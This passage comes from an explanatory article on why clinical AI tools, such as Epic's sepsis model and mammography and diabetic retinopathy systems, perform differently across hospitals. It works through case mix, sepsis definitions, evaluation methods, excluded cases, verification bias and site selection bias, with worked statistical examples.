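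Patel and colleagues combined these nine results with two from Michigan. Their pooled estimate is 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70), with heterogeneity (I²), the estimated share of the variation between results that chance does not explain, at 99.7%. I² is a poor guide to the size of the differences. With tens of thousands of encounters at each hospital, chance contributes so little that even differences of two or three points would give an I² above 90%. The range of results, from 0.54 to 0.72, is more informative. The 95% interval describes only the average, and five of the eleven results fall outside it. A prediction interval, which describes where a new hospital might lie, would be wider.

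### Version 2 in four health systems

Version 2 came out in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and a health system can retrain it on its own past patients before switching it on. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it in four health systems that had all retrained it. The study covers 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays from the period just after each system switched to version 2.

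Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU) each contributed a large academic hospital that treats complicated cases. MetroHealth in Cleveland is a safety-net hospital, which serves many patients with little or no insurance. Emory in Atlanta contributed six hospitals, so its figures are averages across them. To compare the four, Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that alerts caught 60% of the patients with sepsis. The table shows prevalence among the patients they could include in the analysis.

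| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Prevalence of sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

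The 95% interval for each AUROC extends at most about 0.01 to either side, so chance cannot explain the differences between sites. The case-weighted average of the four AUROCs is 0.89 and the site-weighted average is 0.87. The case-weighted average is higher because the largest site, with 46% of the encounters, did best. Among the nine hospitals that used version 1, the largest site did worst, so the case-weighted average was lower than the site-weighted one.

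The sites rank differently on different metrics. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and specificity, but its alerts were correct less often than OHSU's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The formula for positive predictive value can be used to separate the effects of specificity and prevalence. About half of the alerts would be correct with MetroHealth's specificity and OHSU's prevalence, compared with about 8% if the two were swapped. Michigan had the lowest specificity and a fairly low prevalence, and its staff would have seen about seven false alerts for every correct one.

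The thresholds varied even more. Catching 60% of septic patients took a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory. If every site used 37, sensitivity would fall below 60% everywhere but Emory, probably far below at Michigan. Using 14 everywhere would raise sensitivity above 60% at the sites other than Michigan, but with many more false alerts than the table shows. At 25, the score Epic recommends for a first evaluation, sensitivity would be below 60% at Michigan and above 60% at the other three sites. Local retraining may be part of the reason, since it gave each site its own version of the model, and a score of 25 may not mean the same thing in each. Wong and colleagues could not say how the model would have performed without retraining.

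Version 2 beat version 1 at all four sites, on every metric and at every threshold. Version 1's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across these sites, and its positive predictive values from 7% to 14%. A hospital could therefore safely have relied on the average to decide whether to upgrade, but not to estimate how many false alerts its nurses would face.

The comparison may favour version 2 slightly, because staff saw its alerts while version 1 ran in the background. The study's definition of sepsis requires both cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order them, which could make a flagged patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues note that sepsis was about as common after the switch as before, which suggests the effect was small.

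### Counting patients or counting predictions

Hospitals can report different performance for the same system because they measure it differently. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 of the sepsis model in two ways on the same 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, which used the general version without local retraining. The AUROC was 0.86 when each stay counted once and 0.62 when each prediction counted.

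The per-stay method gives each patient a single score. For patients who developed sepsis, this is the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it is the highest score during the whole stay. A false alarm on Monday therefore doesn't count if the patient developed sepsis on Thursday. Patients without sepsis also had little time to reach a high score, since their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis.

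For the per-prediction figure, Tuttle and colleagues looked at the patients still in hospital at each hour after admission, starting with the second. They took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour and averaged the results. The positive predictive value fell from 14.5% per stay to 4% per prediction, so the number of false alerts for each correct one rose from 6 to 24.

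The two methods' results differ by 0.24, more than twice the difference between the best and worst of the four health systems. Two identical hospitals could therefore appear very different if they published results from different methods.

Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual predictions, and their AUROCs fell much less, to between 0.75 and 0.85 when they looked 12 hours ahead. Local retraining may explain some of the difference. Another possible reason is that Tuttle and colleagues compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. Nearly three quarters of the sepsis in their data began within 12 hours of admission. An analysis that pools all hours also compares new arrivals with patients on their fifth day. Such pairs can be easy to rank, as can pairs of patients from two hospitals with different prevalence.

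Tuttle and colleagues consider neither method sufficient. The per-prediction figure is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to respond to each alert, but it depends on choices such as how many hours ahead to look.

### Sicker patients and later onset

Wong and colleagues explain the differences between their four sites mainly by the kind of sepsis treated at each one. Some patients arrive with an infection that is already turning into sepsis. Others develop sepsis days later, after surgery or during another serious illness, and these cases are harder for both doctors and models to detect. At Emory and MetroHealth, 72% and 60% of cases began in the emergency department. At Michigan and OHSU, where the AUROC was lower, the figures were 39% and 44%.

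Four sites are too few to establish the cause, since the two academic hospitals also had longer stays and more sepsis. The nine hospitals that used version 1 show a similar pattern, but the correlation between prevalence and AUROC falls from −0.80 to −0.21 when hospitals A and B are excluded. The study also found worse results where more patients had cancer or several chronic conditions.

Comparing patients within one organisation that uses one model gives better evidence. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, which had trained it on their own data. For predictions of sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. It varied much less between types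 of hospital. When each encounter was counted once, the AUROC was 0.88 at academic centres, 0.90 at community hospitals and 0.89 at small rural ones.

According to Dutta and colleagues, the system performs worse in intensive care than in the emergency department because intensive care patients are more alike. An emergency department treats sprained ankles as well as septic shock, so many patients without sepsis are easy to tell from those with it. Nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal vital signs and blood tests, with or without sepsis.

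Borges-Sa, Macias-Fassio and colleagues (2026), in *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance*, found the same pattern in a Spanish hospital with a different sepsis model they had developed themselves. Its AUROC was 0.975 in the emergency department, 0.945 on surgical wards, 0.880 on medical wards and 0.857 in critical care. They also tested 61 clinical measurements one by one. In the emergency department, 58 differed significantly between patients with and without sepsis. Only 23 did in intensive care, although the smaller number of patients there would also make significant differences harder to find. Pooling the departments hid some useful measurements. The Glasgow Coma Scale, a score for level of consciousness, differed significantly in eight of the nine departments but not in the hospital as a whole.

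Easy comparisons between patients with and without sepsis have a large effect on a hospital's overall AUROC. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of sepsis cases. The overall figure was higher because 68% of encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Few of these patients had sepsis, and the model could easily rank them below those who did.

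A hypothetical model shows how much this could matter between hospitals. Suppose it ranks a septic patient above 75% of the other admitted patients and above 95% of the patients who go home from the emergency department. If 30% of the patients without sepsis go home, the AUROC is

0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.81.

If 80% of them go home, it is

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.91.

That is almost the whole difference between Michigan and MetroHealth, though the model treats every patient the same way at both hospitals. The real sites do differ in this respect, with a median encounter of about five hours at Emory and MetroHealth, 22 hours at Michigan and 30 hours at OHSU. Wong and colleagues did not report results for admitted patients alone, so we can't tell how much of the difference would remain among them.

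Age has a similar effect on false alerts. In Tuttle and colleagues' data, a threshold of 25 gave a specificity of 99% for patients under 34 and 68% for those over 69. Overall specificity was 88%, and about a quarter of the patients were over 69. At a hospital where half the patients without sepsis were over 69 and the rates for each age group stayed the same, specificity would be about 81%, so about 19% of these patients would set off a false alert instead of 12%.

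### Different definitions of sepsis

No single test confirms sepsis, so researchers identify cases by applying rules to hospital records. Dutta and colleagues compared three common sets of rules on the same patients and scores.

| Definition | Main use | Septic encounters | Median time from arrival to onset | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | Quality reporting to Medicare | 2,366 | 5.8 hours | 0.94 |
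| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 4.1 hours | 0.89 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 1.7 hours | 0.85 |

The definition alone changed the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the gap between the best and worst of the four health systems. Timing may be one reason, since half of the cases under the surveillance definition began within 1.7 hours of arrival, when the record contained little for the model to use. It also matters that Mass General Brigham had trained the model on Sepsis-3, although the model did even better on SEP-1.

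Different definitions of sepsis also explain some of the disagreement over version 1. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the 2021 Michigan study, told University of Michigan IHPI that Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing habits vary between hospitals and even between departments. Epic had also set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over definitions. Dutta and colleagues cite another evaluation of version 1 that used diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, the top of the range Epic reported.

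Measured sensitivity also depends on the time window. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied version 1 on 145,885 emergency visits at two public hospitals in Houston. Over the whole hospital stay, alerts appeared for 41.5% of the patients with sepsis. When an alert counted only if sepsis followed within six hours, the reported sensitivity was 14.7%. Even that figure is too high, because the calculation counted 1,703 septic patients with an alert outside the window as patients without sepsis. Counting them as missed cases would lower sensitivity to 550 of 5,433, or 10%.

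Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3 at all four sites, so different definitions of sepsis cannot explain their results. But the same definition can still pick out different patients at different hospitals. Their version requires a culture of blood or another body fluid and at least two doses of antibiotics. Where doctors order cultures freely, more mild cases will meet the definition. Patients whose sepsis nobody noticed or treated will not meet it at any hospital.

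### Equipment and software

The performance of a model that reads medical images depends on the device that took them. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial cancer detector on 22,673 mammograms from three types of device at six Swiss screening sites. They compared a single threshold for all devices with a separate threshold for each type, and found that performance differed considerably between types. The sample included only 130 cancers, an average of 43 per device type. If sensitivity were 80%, chance alone could shift the measured sensitivity for one type by about 12 percentage points in either direction, so a hospital should treat thresholds from a sample of this size as provisional.

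A threshold can also need recalibrating when a system moves from stored images to daily use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services. The system found more cancers than the first human reader (a sensitivity of 54.1% against 43.7%), and its specificity was only slightly lower. The researchers then ran it on current cases at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, and the data differed enough that they had to recalibrate the threshold.

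The inputs to sepsis models also depend on local systems. Version 2 needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour, and hospitals differ in how quickly they can draw and analyse blood. Even inputs with the same name can mean different things, as happened with a model that predicts readmissions.

### Staff routines

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a high score could simply reflect their suspicion. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in 77,582 stays at Michigan. With all scores up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. With only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it was 0.62. Also excluding scores from after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics,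 fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, lowered it to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

In 85% of the septic stays, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Scores from before the first order also draw on a shorter record, so the drop in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47 cannot all be attributed to the model's reliance on cues from doctors. Still, an AUROC of 0.47 means version 1 was almost useless to a doctor who did not yet suspect sepsis.

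Where doctors test and treat early, the model can use their orders as clues before the official onset of sepsis, which can raise its measured AUROC even though these doctors need the alerts least. Kamran and colleagues studied only one hospital, so the size of this effect between hospitals is unknown.

Version 2 seems to depend less on such clues. Wong and colleagues found that its AUROC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, removing scores from after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference under Sepsis-3, but removing those from after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. Dutta and colleagues also report that this second restriction raised a measure of how often alerts are correct from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests the restriction changed which patients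 counted, so the missing clue may not fully explain the lower AUROC.

Hospitals also decide what happens after an alert. Many mute further alerts about the same patient for some hours to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the per-prediction AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53. They suspect that early false alarms, which were common in patients who later developed sepsis, caused later, well-timed alerts to be muted. Two hospitals with the same model and similar patients could therefore get different results just because one mutes alerts.

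Routines probably matter even more for a system that gives advice in words. The study of the language-model assistant at Penda Health's clinics measured the errors clinicians made when using it, so each clinic's result depends on its staff as well as on the model.

### Dividing a gap among its causes

A hospital with disappointing results may have older patients, different machines and different routines all at once, and it needs to know which of these to address. *Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2021) proposes a way to divide the performance gap between two sites among several causes.

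To see how much of the AUROC gap between two sites comes from differences in their patients, an analyst can match the new site to the old one, one characteristic at a time. If men account for 60% of the X-rays at the old site and 30% at the new one, the analyst draws a sample from the new site in which 60% come from men, then measures the AUROC again. The part of the gap that disappears is due to the difference in sex ratio. The analyst can then match age and other characteristics as well.

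The difficulty is that the answer depends on the order. Suppose a model loses 10 points at a new site. Matching the camera angle alone recovers 4 points, matching the patients' other illnesses alone recovers 3, and matching both recovers 5. If the analyst starts with the angle, it gets credit for 4 points and illness for 1. If the analyst starts with illness, it gets 3 points and the angle gets 2. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average over all possible orders. Here the angle gets 3 points and illness gets 2, which leaves 5 unexplained. For *n* factors the general formula is

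contribution of factor *i* = sum over all sets S without *i* of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [R(S and *i*) − R(S)],

where R(S) is the number of points recovered by matching the factors in S, and |S| is the number of factors in it. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before *i*. Kitagawa's formula is the special case with two factors, case mix and performance.

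Wu and colleagues applied the method to models that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They trained one model at each site and tested it at the other two. The table shows how much each model's AUROC dropped at the other sites compared with its home site.

| Trained at | Tested at | Total loss | Other illnesses | X-ray view | Age, sex and image size | Unexplained |
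|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Stanford | 0.135 | 0.006 | 0.034 | 0.000 | 0.094 |
| NIH | Beth Israel | 0.147 | 0.028 | 0.053 | 0.007 | 0.059 |
| Stanford | NIH | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.029 |
| Stanford | Beth Israel | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.031 |
| Beth Israel | NIH | 0.051 | 0.016 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.034 |
| Beth Israel | Stanford | 0.059 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.058 |

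The X-ray view, meaning whether the beam enters the patient from the front, back or side, explained more of the NIH model's performance loss than any other factor. The method explained 60% of the loss in the best case, 27% on average and almost nothing between Stanford and Beth Israel. It can only use fields that all sites record, and these collections had few in common. Differences in how each site produced its labels probably also account for some of the unexplained loss. Wu and colleagues mention an informal estimate that this kind of noise could affect up to 15% of the Beth Israel labels.

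The smallest contributions in the table mean little because they are within the sampling error. Wu and colleagues randomly sampled from the 120 possible orders of the five factors until the standard error was below 0.005, and several of the figures are smaller than that. A large contribution doesn't prove a cause either. Patients who are too ill to stand often have their X-rays taken from the front in bed, so matching the view also makes the patients more alike in how ill they are. A hospital that changed only its X-ray technique might therefore not recover the 0.053.

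### Finding the patients behind a drop

Shapley values explain an average loss, but the loss may fall mostly on one group of patients. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a procedure that looks first for such groups and then for causes.

It starts by splitting the change in a model's error rate into two parts:

change in error = effect of different patients + effect of different outcomes among similar patients.

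The first part applies the old hospital's error rate for each kind of patient to the new hospital's patients. The second part is the remaining difference, which comes from the hospitals' different error rates for the same kinds of patient. Unlike Kitagawa's formula, this method changes the patient mix first and the error rates second, without averaging in the result of the reverse order.

SHIFT then tests each part separately. The analyst sets in advance the smallest group worth attention, such as 5% of patients, and the largest acceptable drop in performance. SHIFT uses half of the data to find the group that seems to have the largest drop, and the other half to test whether that drop exceeds the limit. This guards against flagging groups that do badly only by chance.

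If a group fails the test, SHIFT checks each variable to see whether a change in that variable alone could account for the losses. It flags every variable that the data cannot rule out, so a flag is a reason to investigate, not a finding. With little data, the test can rule out few variables, and many flags will be false leads.

Singh and colleagues tried the procedure on a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital unexpectedly after discharge. They trained it at an academic hospital and moved it to a safety-net hospital, where accuracy was 6.1% lower. In a group that made up 42% of the new hospital's patients, it was 15.4% lower. If the group was about as large at the first hospital, the drop in accuracy for that group accounts for roughly the whole loss.

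SHIFT flagged the number of earlier emergency visits most strongly for both parts of the change. Singh and colleagues suspected that this variable meant something different at the two hospitals, and found that the hospitals had extracted it from their records in different ways. After they corrected this, the test for different patients no longer found a group with a significant loss. Part of the apparent difference between the two populations came from the database queries, which a hospital can fix without retraining anything.

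The procedure needs a lot of data. In simulations with 8,000 records from each site, it detected a harmful change in patients 94% of the time, but a harmful change in outcomes only 56% of the time. A small hospital could easily get a reassuring result by chance.

Knowing which patients a model has become less accurate for can also lead to a better fix. In another test, Singh and colleagues applied a model from Nebraska to people in Louisiana to predict who has public health insurance. Retraining the model for everyone raised its AUROC from 0.692 to 0.730. Updating it only for the affected group, using only the demographic variables that SHIFT had flagged, raised it to 0.748. Full retraining also made predictions worse for some people. In one group, its AUROC was 0.418, compared with 0.664 for the targeted update. The real difference may be smaller, because the intervals for that group are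 wide and overlap, and Singh and colleagues chose that group because full retraining did badly there.

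## Cases and sites that never enter the average

The comparisons between hospitals so far use only cases for which researchers had both a score and an outcome, but many cases lack one or the other. To affect a published figure, a case has to pass four steps: the system receives it, the system scores it, someone establishes the true outcome, and the analyst counts it. A case that drops out at any step is missing from both the numerator and the denominator of the metric.

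The effect of excluding cases depends on which ones drop out. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with sepsis and the system flags 80 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. If an analyst removes 10 of the missed patients because their records are incomplete, sensitivity rises to 80 of 90, or 89%. Suppose instead that the system crashes for 20 of the 100 patients at random and flags 64 of the other 80. Sensitivity among the scored patients is still 80%, but 36 patients with sepsis got no alert instead of 20.

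### Sepsis in the first hour

Version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model needs a blood count to give a reliable score in the first hour of a visit. When Wong and colleagues tested it, they discarded first-hour scores without a blood count and excluded every patient who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. They then set the threshold at each site so that alerts caught 60% of the remaining patients with sepsis.

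| | Michigan | OHSU | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity among the remaining cases | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity if the excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |
| Sensitivity needed among the remaining cases to catch 60% of all | 86% | 71% | 67% | 75% |

The last two rows are not in the study but follow from its figures. At Michigan, for example, 60% of the remaining 69.9% is 42%. The calculation assumes that no excluded patient got a useful alert before sepsis began. Wong and colleagues support this assumption, writing that up to 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients had no reliable prediction before onset. Still, the model did produce some of the discarded scores, and a few may have set off an alert in practice. The true figures could also be lower, because the study separately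 excluded patients who developed sepsis before the model had scored them.

When the sepsis cases excluded from the study are counted, four sites that had looked identical on sensitivity differ by up to 12 points. MetroHealth, which had the best AUROC, ranks third on this adjusted sensitivity. For the model to catch 60% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, it would have to catch 86% of those that remained in the study. That would require an alert threshold well below 14, and staff would get even more than the seven false alerts per correct one they already faced.

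The exclusion is reasonable for judging how well the scores rank patients. Someone who meets the criteria within an hour of arriving is probably visibly ill, and doctors may notice without the software. But a hospital that wants to know how much of its sepsis the software will catch should use the lower figure. Faster blood tests at Michigan could also give more patients a reliable early score without any change to the model, but the published 60% would not reflect that improvement.

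### A trial in 178 centres

In late 2020, Moscow's health authorities ran one of the largest early trials of medical AI. They sent chest X-rays from 178 hospitals and outpatient clinics to competing AI systems, which judged whether each image showed an abnormality. *A 178-clinical-center experiment of integrating AI solutions for lung pathology diagnosis* (Ibragimov, Arzamasov et al., 2023) describes one of the best performers and reports its counts for the month.

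| Step | X-rays | Share of those received |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 20,494 | 100% |
| Analysed | 17,888 | 87% |
| Analysed, with a usable reference diagnosis | 11,902 | 58% |

The AUROC was 0.77 on those 11,902 X-rays, and the other 42% did not affect it. Of the excluded X-rays, 2,458 had data transfer problems and 148 took longer than the permitted six and a half minutes. The largest group, 5,986 X-rays, went through the system, but the organisers' software could not unambiguously extract a diagnosis for them from a radiologist's report.

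An X-ray that never gets a result is a failure for anyone relying on the system, although in this trial radiologists read the images in the normal way. Sensitivity was 84% at the chosen threshold, but it falls to about 73% if X-rays without a result are counted as misses. This estimate assumes that abnormalities were as common among those X-rays as among the rest, and that the system did equally well with and without a usable diagnosis. The second assumption may be too generous. Radiologists tend to write ambiguous reports when they are unsure, so the X-rays without a usable diagnosis were probably harder than average.

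Sixteen companies and one research institution took part. Their systems failed to produce a report for technical reasons in about 5% of cases on average, and the published accuracy figures exclude those cases. A buyer who compared only accuracy would not learn which product failed this way most often.

The article breaks the results down by disease and by type of care, but not by centre. The type of care made a large difference for some diseases. For pneumonia, the AUROC was 0.90 among inpatients and 0.78 among outpatients, so results probably varied between centres too. It is also unclear which centres had the failed transfers. The average centre sent about 115 X-rays that month, so the 2,458 lost images equal a month's output from about 21 average centres. Every centre could have lost a few images, or a few clinics with bad connections could have received almost nothing.

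### Images the system refuses to read

Some systems are designed to reject poor images. Google developed one that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand that used the system. They found a conflict between the image quality the model required and the quality the clinics could achieve.

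The system had an accuracy above 90% in the laboratory. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, though some nurses believed the rejected photographs showed healthy eyes. Slow connections further reduced the number of patients screened, because each upload took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. Rejected images and slow uploads do not lower an accuracy figure that covers only graded images.

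Later evaluations of the same system found good accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reported a sensitivity of 91.4% for sight-threatening disease at nine Thai primary care sites, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images. The programme referred 31.5% of patients to a specialist, a figure that includes people whose images the system could not grade.

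Image rejection remained common in India. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) had eye specialists grade 4,537 randomly chosen images from 45 sites. The AI classified 20.9% as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the specialists, so it rejected at least 351 images that the specialists could read. The AI rejected 32.5% of images from patients over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger patients. A clinic with many elderly patients would therefore get results for a smaller share of its images, even with the same camera and software.

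Sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0% among gradable images. The specialists identified 146 severe cases, and the AI underestimated the severity of four. Four misses give 97.0% only if about 132 severe cases were counted, so the AI probably declined to grade the other 14 or so. It correctly labelled about 128 of the 146 as severe, or 88%.

No patient with severe disease went home without a referral. The AI graded the four underestimated cases as moderate disease, which also led to a referral, and the programme referred everyone with an ungradable image. Referring ungradable images protects patients, but it makes the miss rate a poor measure of the system. A clinic whose camera produced only unreadable images would refer everyone and also have a miss rate of zero. The problem would show up only in the number of unnecessary referrals, which specificity among gradable images excludes.

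A system can also accept images it should reject. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, an AI at an Indian health centre accepted 99.5% of 686 eyes. Human graders found 50 of the eyes ungradable, often because of cataracts, and the AI recognised 8% of those. It gave answers for the rest, which nobody could check from the photographs. Comparing the two designs on accuracy alone would not show that they differ in which images they accept.

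Head-to-head tests have a similar weakness. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* compares two products, IDx-DR and RetCAD, on the 758 patients who remained after exclusions. The researchers first excluded 84 patients whose images IDx-DR rejected, then 21 more whose images RetCAD rejected, and finally 2 whose images the human graders could not read. Using the same patients for both products allows a fair comparison of their grading ability, but it does not penalize a product for rejecting difficult images.

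Exclusions also change how much each site counts. A Brazilian evaluation, *Advancing healthcare with artificial intelligence*, kept all of the images from one source but only 19% of those from another, TeleOftalmo. TeleOftalmo's share of the images fell from 85% in the original set to 58% in the analysis. The exclusions therefore reduced its weight in the pooled figures even before anyone chose between a case-weighted and a site-weighted average.

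Some exclusions are part of the product's intended use. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a British study in which Google's mammography system replaced one of two human readers. About 8.7% of cases, including those of women with breast implants, still needed two human readers, so the estimated saving in readings was 46% instead of 50%. At a screening service where 20% of women were ineligible, the saving would be 40%, even with no change in the AI's accuracy.

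### Outcomes that depend on the alert

A case can also lack an outcome because nobody looked for one. Staff are more likely to order a test after an alert, and the condition is often found through that test. If the system misses a patient and nobody tests them, they appear in the records as healthy. Statisticians call the resulting error *verification bias*.

Its size is easy to calculate. Let *s* be the true sensitivity, *a* the share of flagged true cases that staff confirm, and *b* the share of unflagged true cases that they confirm. Then

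measured sensitivity = (s × a) / (s × a + (1 − s) × b).

Measured sensitivity is correct if *a* and *b* are equal, even when staff confirm only half of the cases, but it is too high if *b* is smaller than *a*.

Two hypothetical hospitals each have 100 true cases, of which the system flags 60. The first hospital confirms 90% of cases whether or not there was an alert. It records 54 flagged and 36 unflagged cases, which gives the correct sensitivity of 60%. The second hospital relies on the system, so it also confirms 90% of flagged cases but only 30% of the others. It records 54 flagged and 12 unflagged cases and reports a sensitivity of 82%. The second hospital's reported sensitivity is 22 points higher, even though it diagnosed only 66 patients, compared with 90 at the first.

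Wong and colleagues' study has a version of this problem, because it counted patients as septic only if they had received cultures and antibiotics. The steady rate of sepsis after the switch to version 2 does not rule the problem out, because the old model had already been raising alerts at all four sites. The comparison therefore cannot show what the rate would be without alerts.

Where staff never follow up on alerts, there may be no outcomes to average. US regulators alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking how often its face-recognition alerts were wrong. Without such tracking, an operator can report how many alerts it received but not how many were correct.

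### Sites that drop out or never join

Whole sites can drop out of the average, just as cases can. If 16 of 20 equal-sized sites have an accuracy of 90% and the other four have 70%, the average is 86%. If the four weak sites then switch the system off, the average rises to 90% although no site has improved. Switching it off may well be the right decision for their patients, but a reader who sees only the two averages would conclude that the product got better.

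Before using AI, the organisers of the Moscow programme tested two studies from each of 295 scanners and X-ray machines (Andreychenko, Logunova and colleagues, 2022, *A methodology for selection and quality control*). Images from 11% of the CT scanners, 29% of the X-ray machines and 32% of the mammography machines were incompatible with the AI. Some machines worked with one AI model but not another, so two vendors' averages could cover different sets of sites. The organisers also disconnected the AI from machines where technical defects persisted during use, after which those machines could add no diagnostic errors to the average.

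Products disappear from the record too. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* reports that the programme had used 52 AI models on 13.9 million studies by 2025. *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Multi-Target Artificial Intelligence Service* evaluated a product from the programme, but excluded suspended and discontinued products from the selection. That makes sense for someone buying a product now, but it doesn't show how a product chosen at the start would have performed for a hospital.

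The sites that join first may also differ from those that join later. The best evidence comes from outside AI. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, studied Opower, a company that mailed households energy-saving tips and comparisons with their neighbours' consumption. Electric utilities tested the letters in 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households. Because each trial was randomised, it reliably measured the effect at its own site, so poor measurement could not explain differences between early and late sites.

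Allcott used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the average effect at the next 101, adjusting for differences between their households. The predictions were too high by 0.41 to 0.66 percentage points, which is between a fifth and a third of the energy savings of about 2% that press reports cited at the time. This kind of error is called *site selection bias*, and it arises when a site's chance of adopting or testing a programme is related to how well the programme works there.

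Utilities in wealthy, environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more strongly to it. Within each area, utilities often started with the households that used the most electricity and had the most to save. Investor-owned utilities tended to join later and saw smaller effects. Starting where a programme works best is a sensible use of money, but it makes early averages a poor forecast even if nobody hides bad results. Allcott found signs that even the 111 sites differed from the rest of the country in ways the data did not record, so more trials did not guarantee an accurate forecast.

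Medicine has a similar pattern. Allcott found that, compared with other American hospitals, those that had hosted clinical trials were larger, performed more surgery, offered more advanced technology and had lower death rates from heart attacks and pneumonia. In the 1990s, two large trials of an operation on the carotid artery in the neck admitted only experienced surgeons with low death rates. The operation became nearly twice as common after the trials, and death rates were significantly higher at hospitals that had not taken part.

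It is less clear whether AI results have the same bias. Epic reported in August 2025 that 731 hospitals used version 2 of its sepsis model, and Wong and colleagues' study covers nine of them. All nine had retrained the model on local data, and their health systems had researchers able to check it. The model might perform worse at a hospital with neither, but the two academic centres in the study had the lowest AUROCs, so it could perform better at an ordinary community hospital. Selection could bias the results in either direction, and nine hospitals are too few to tell which.

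### Publishing the missing cases

An operator can expose these losses by publishing the number of cases at each of the four steps for every site, with the reason for each loss. The Moscow counts are a good model, but they would need to be available for each of the 178 centres. The list should include sites that never started or switched the system off, with their last results. Operators of image-based systems should also report the share of patients with readable images alongside accuracy. Digital Diagnostics' *AI diagnostic system accuracy holds up to industry standards* describes a trial of an eye-screening product that reported both, with a sensitivity of 87.2%, a specificity of 90.7% and readable images for 96.1% of patients.

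The counts also make it possible to calculate how much the missing cases could matter. If a site counted a share *r* of its true cases and sensitivity among them was *s*, sensitivity for all true cases must lie between

r × s (the system missed every uncounted case) and r × s + (1 − r) (it flagged every uncounted case).

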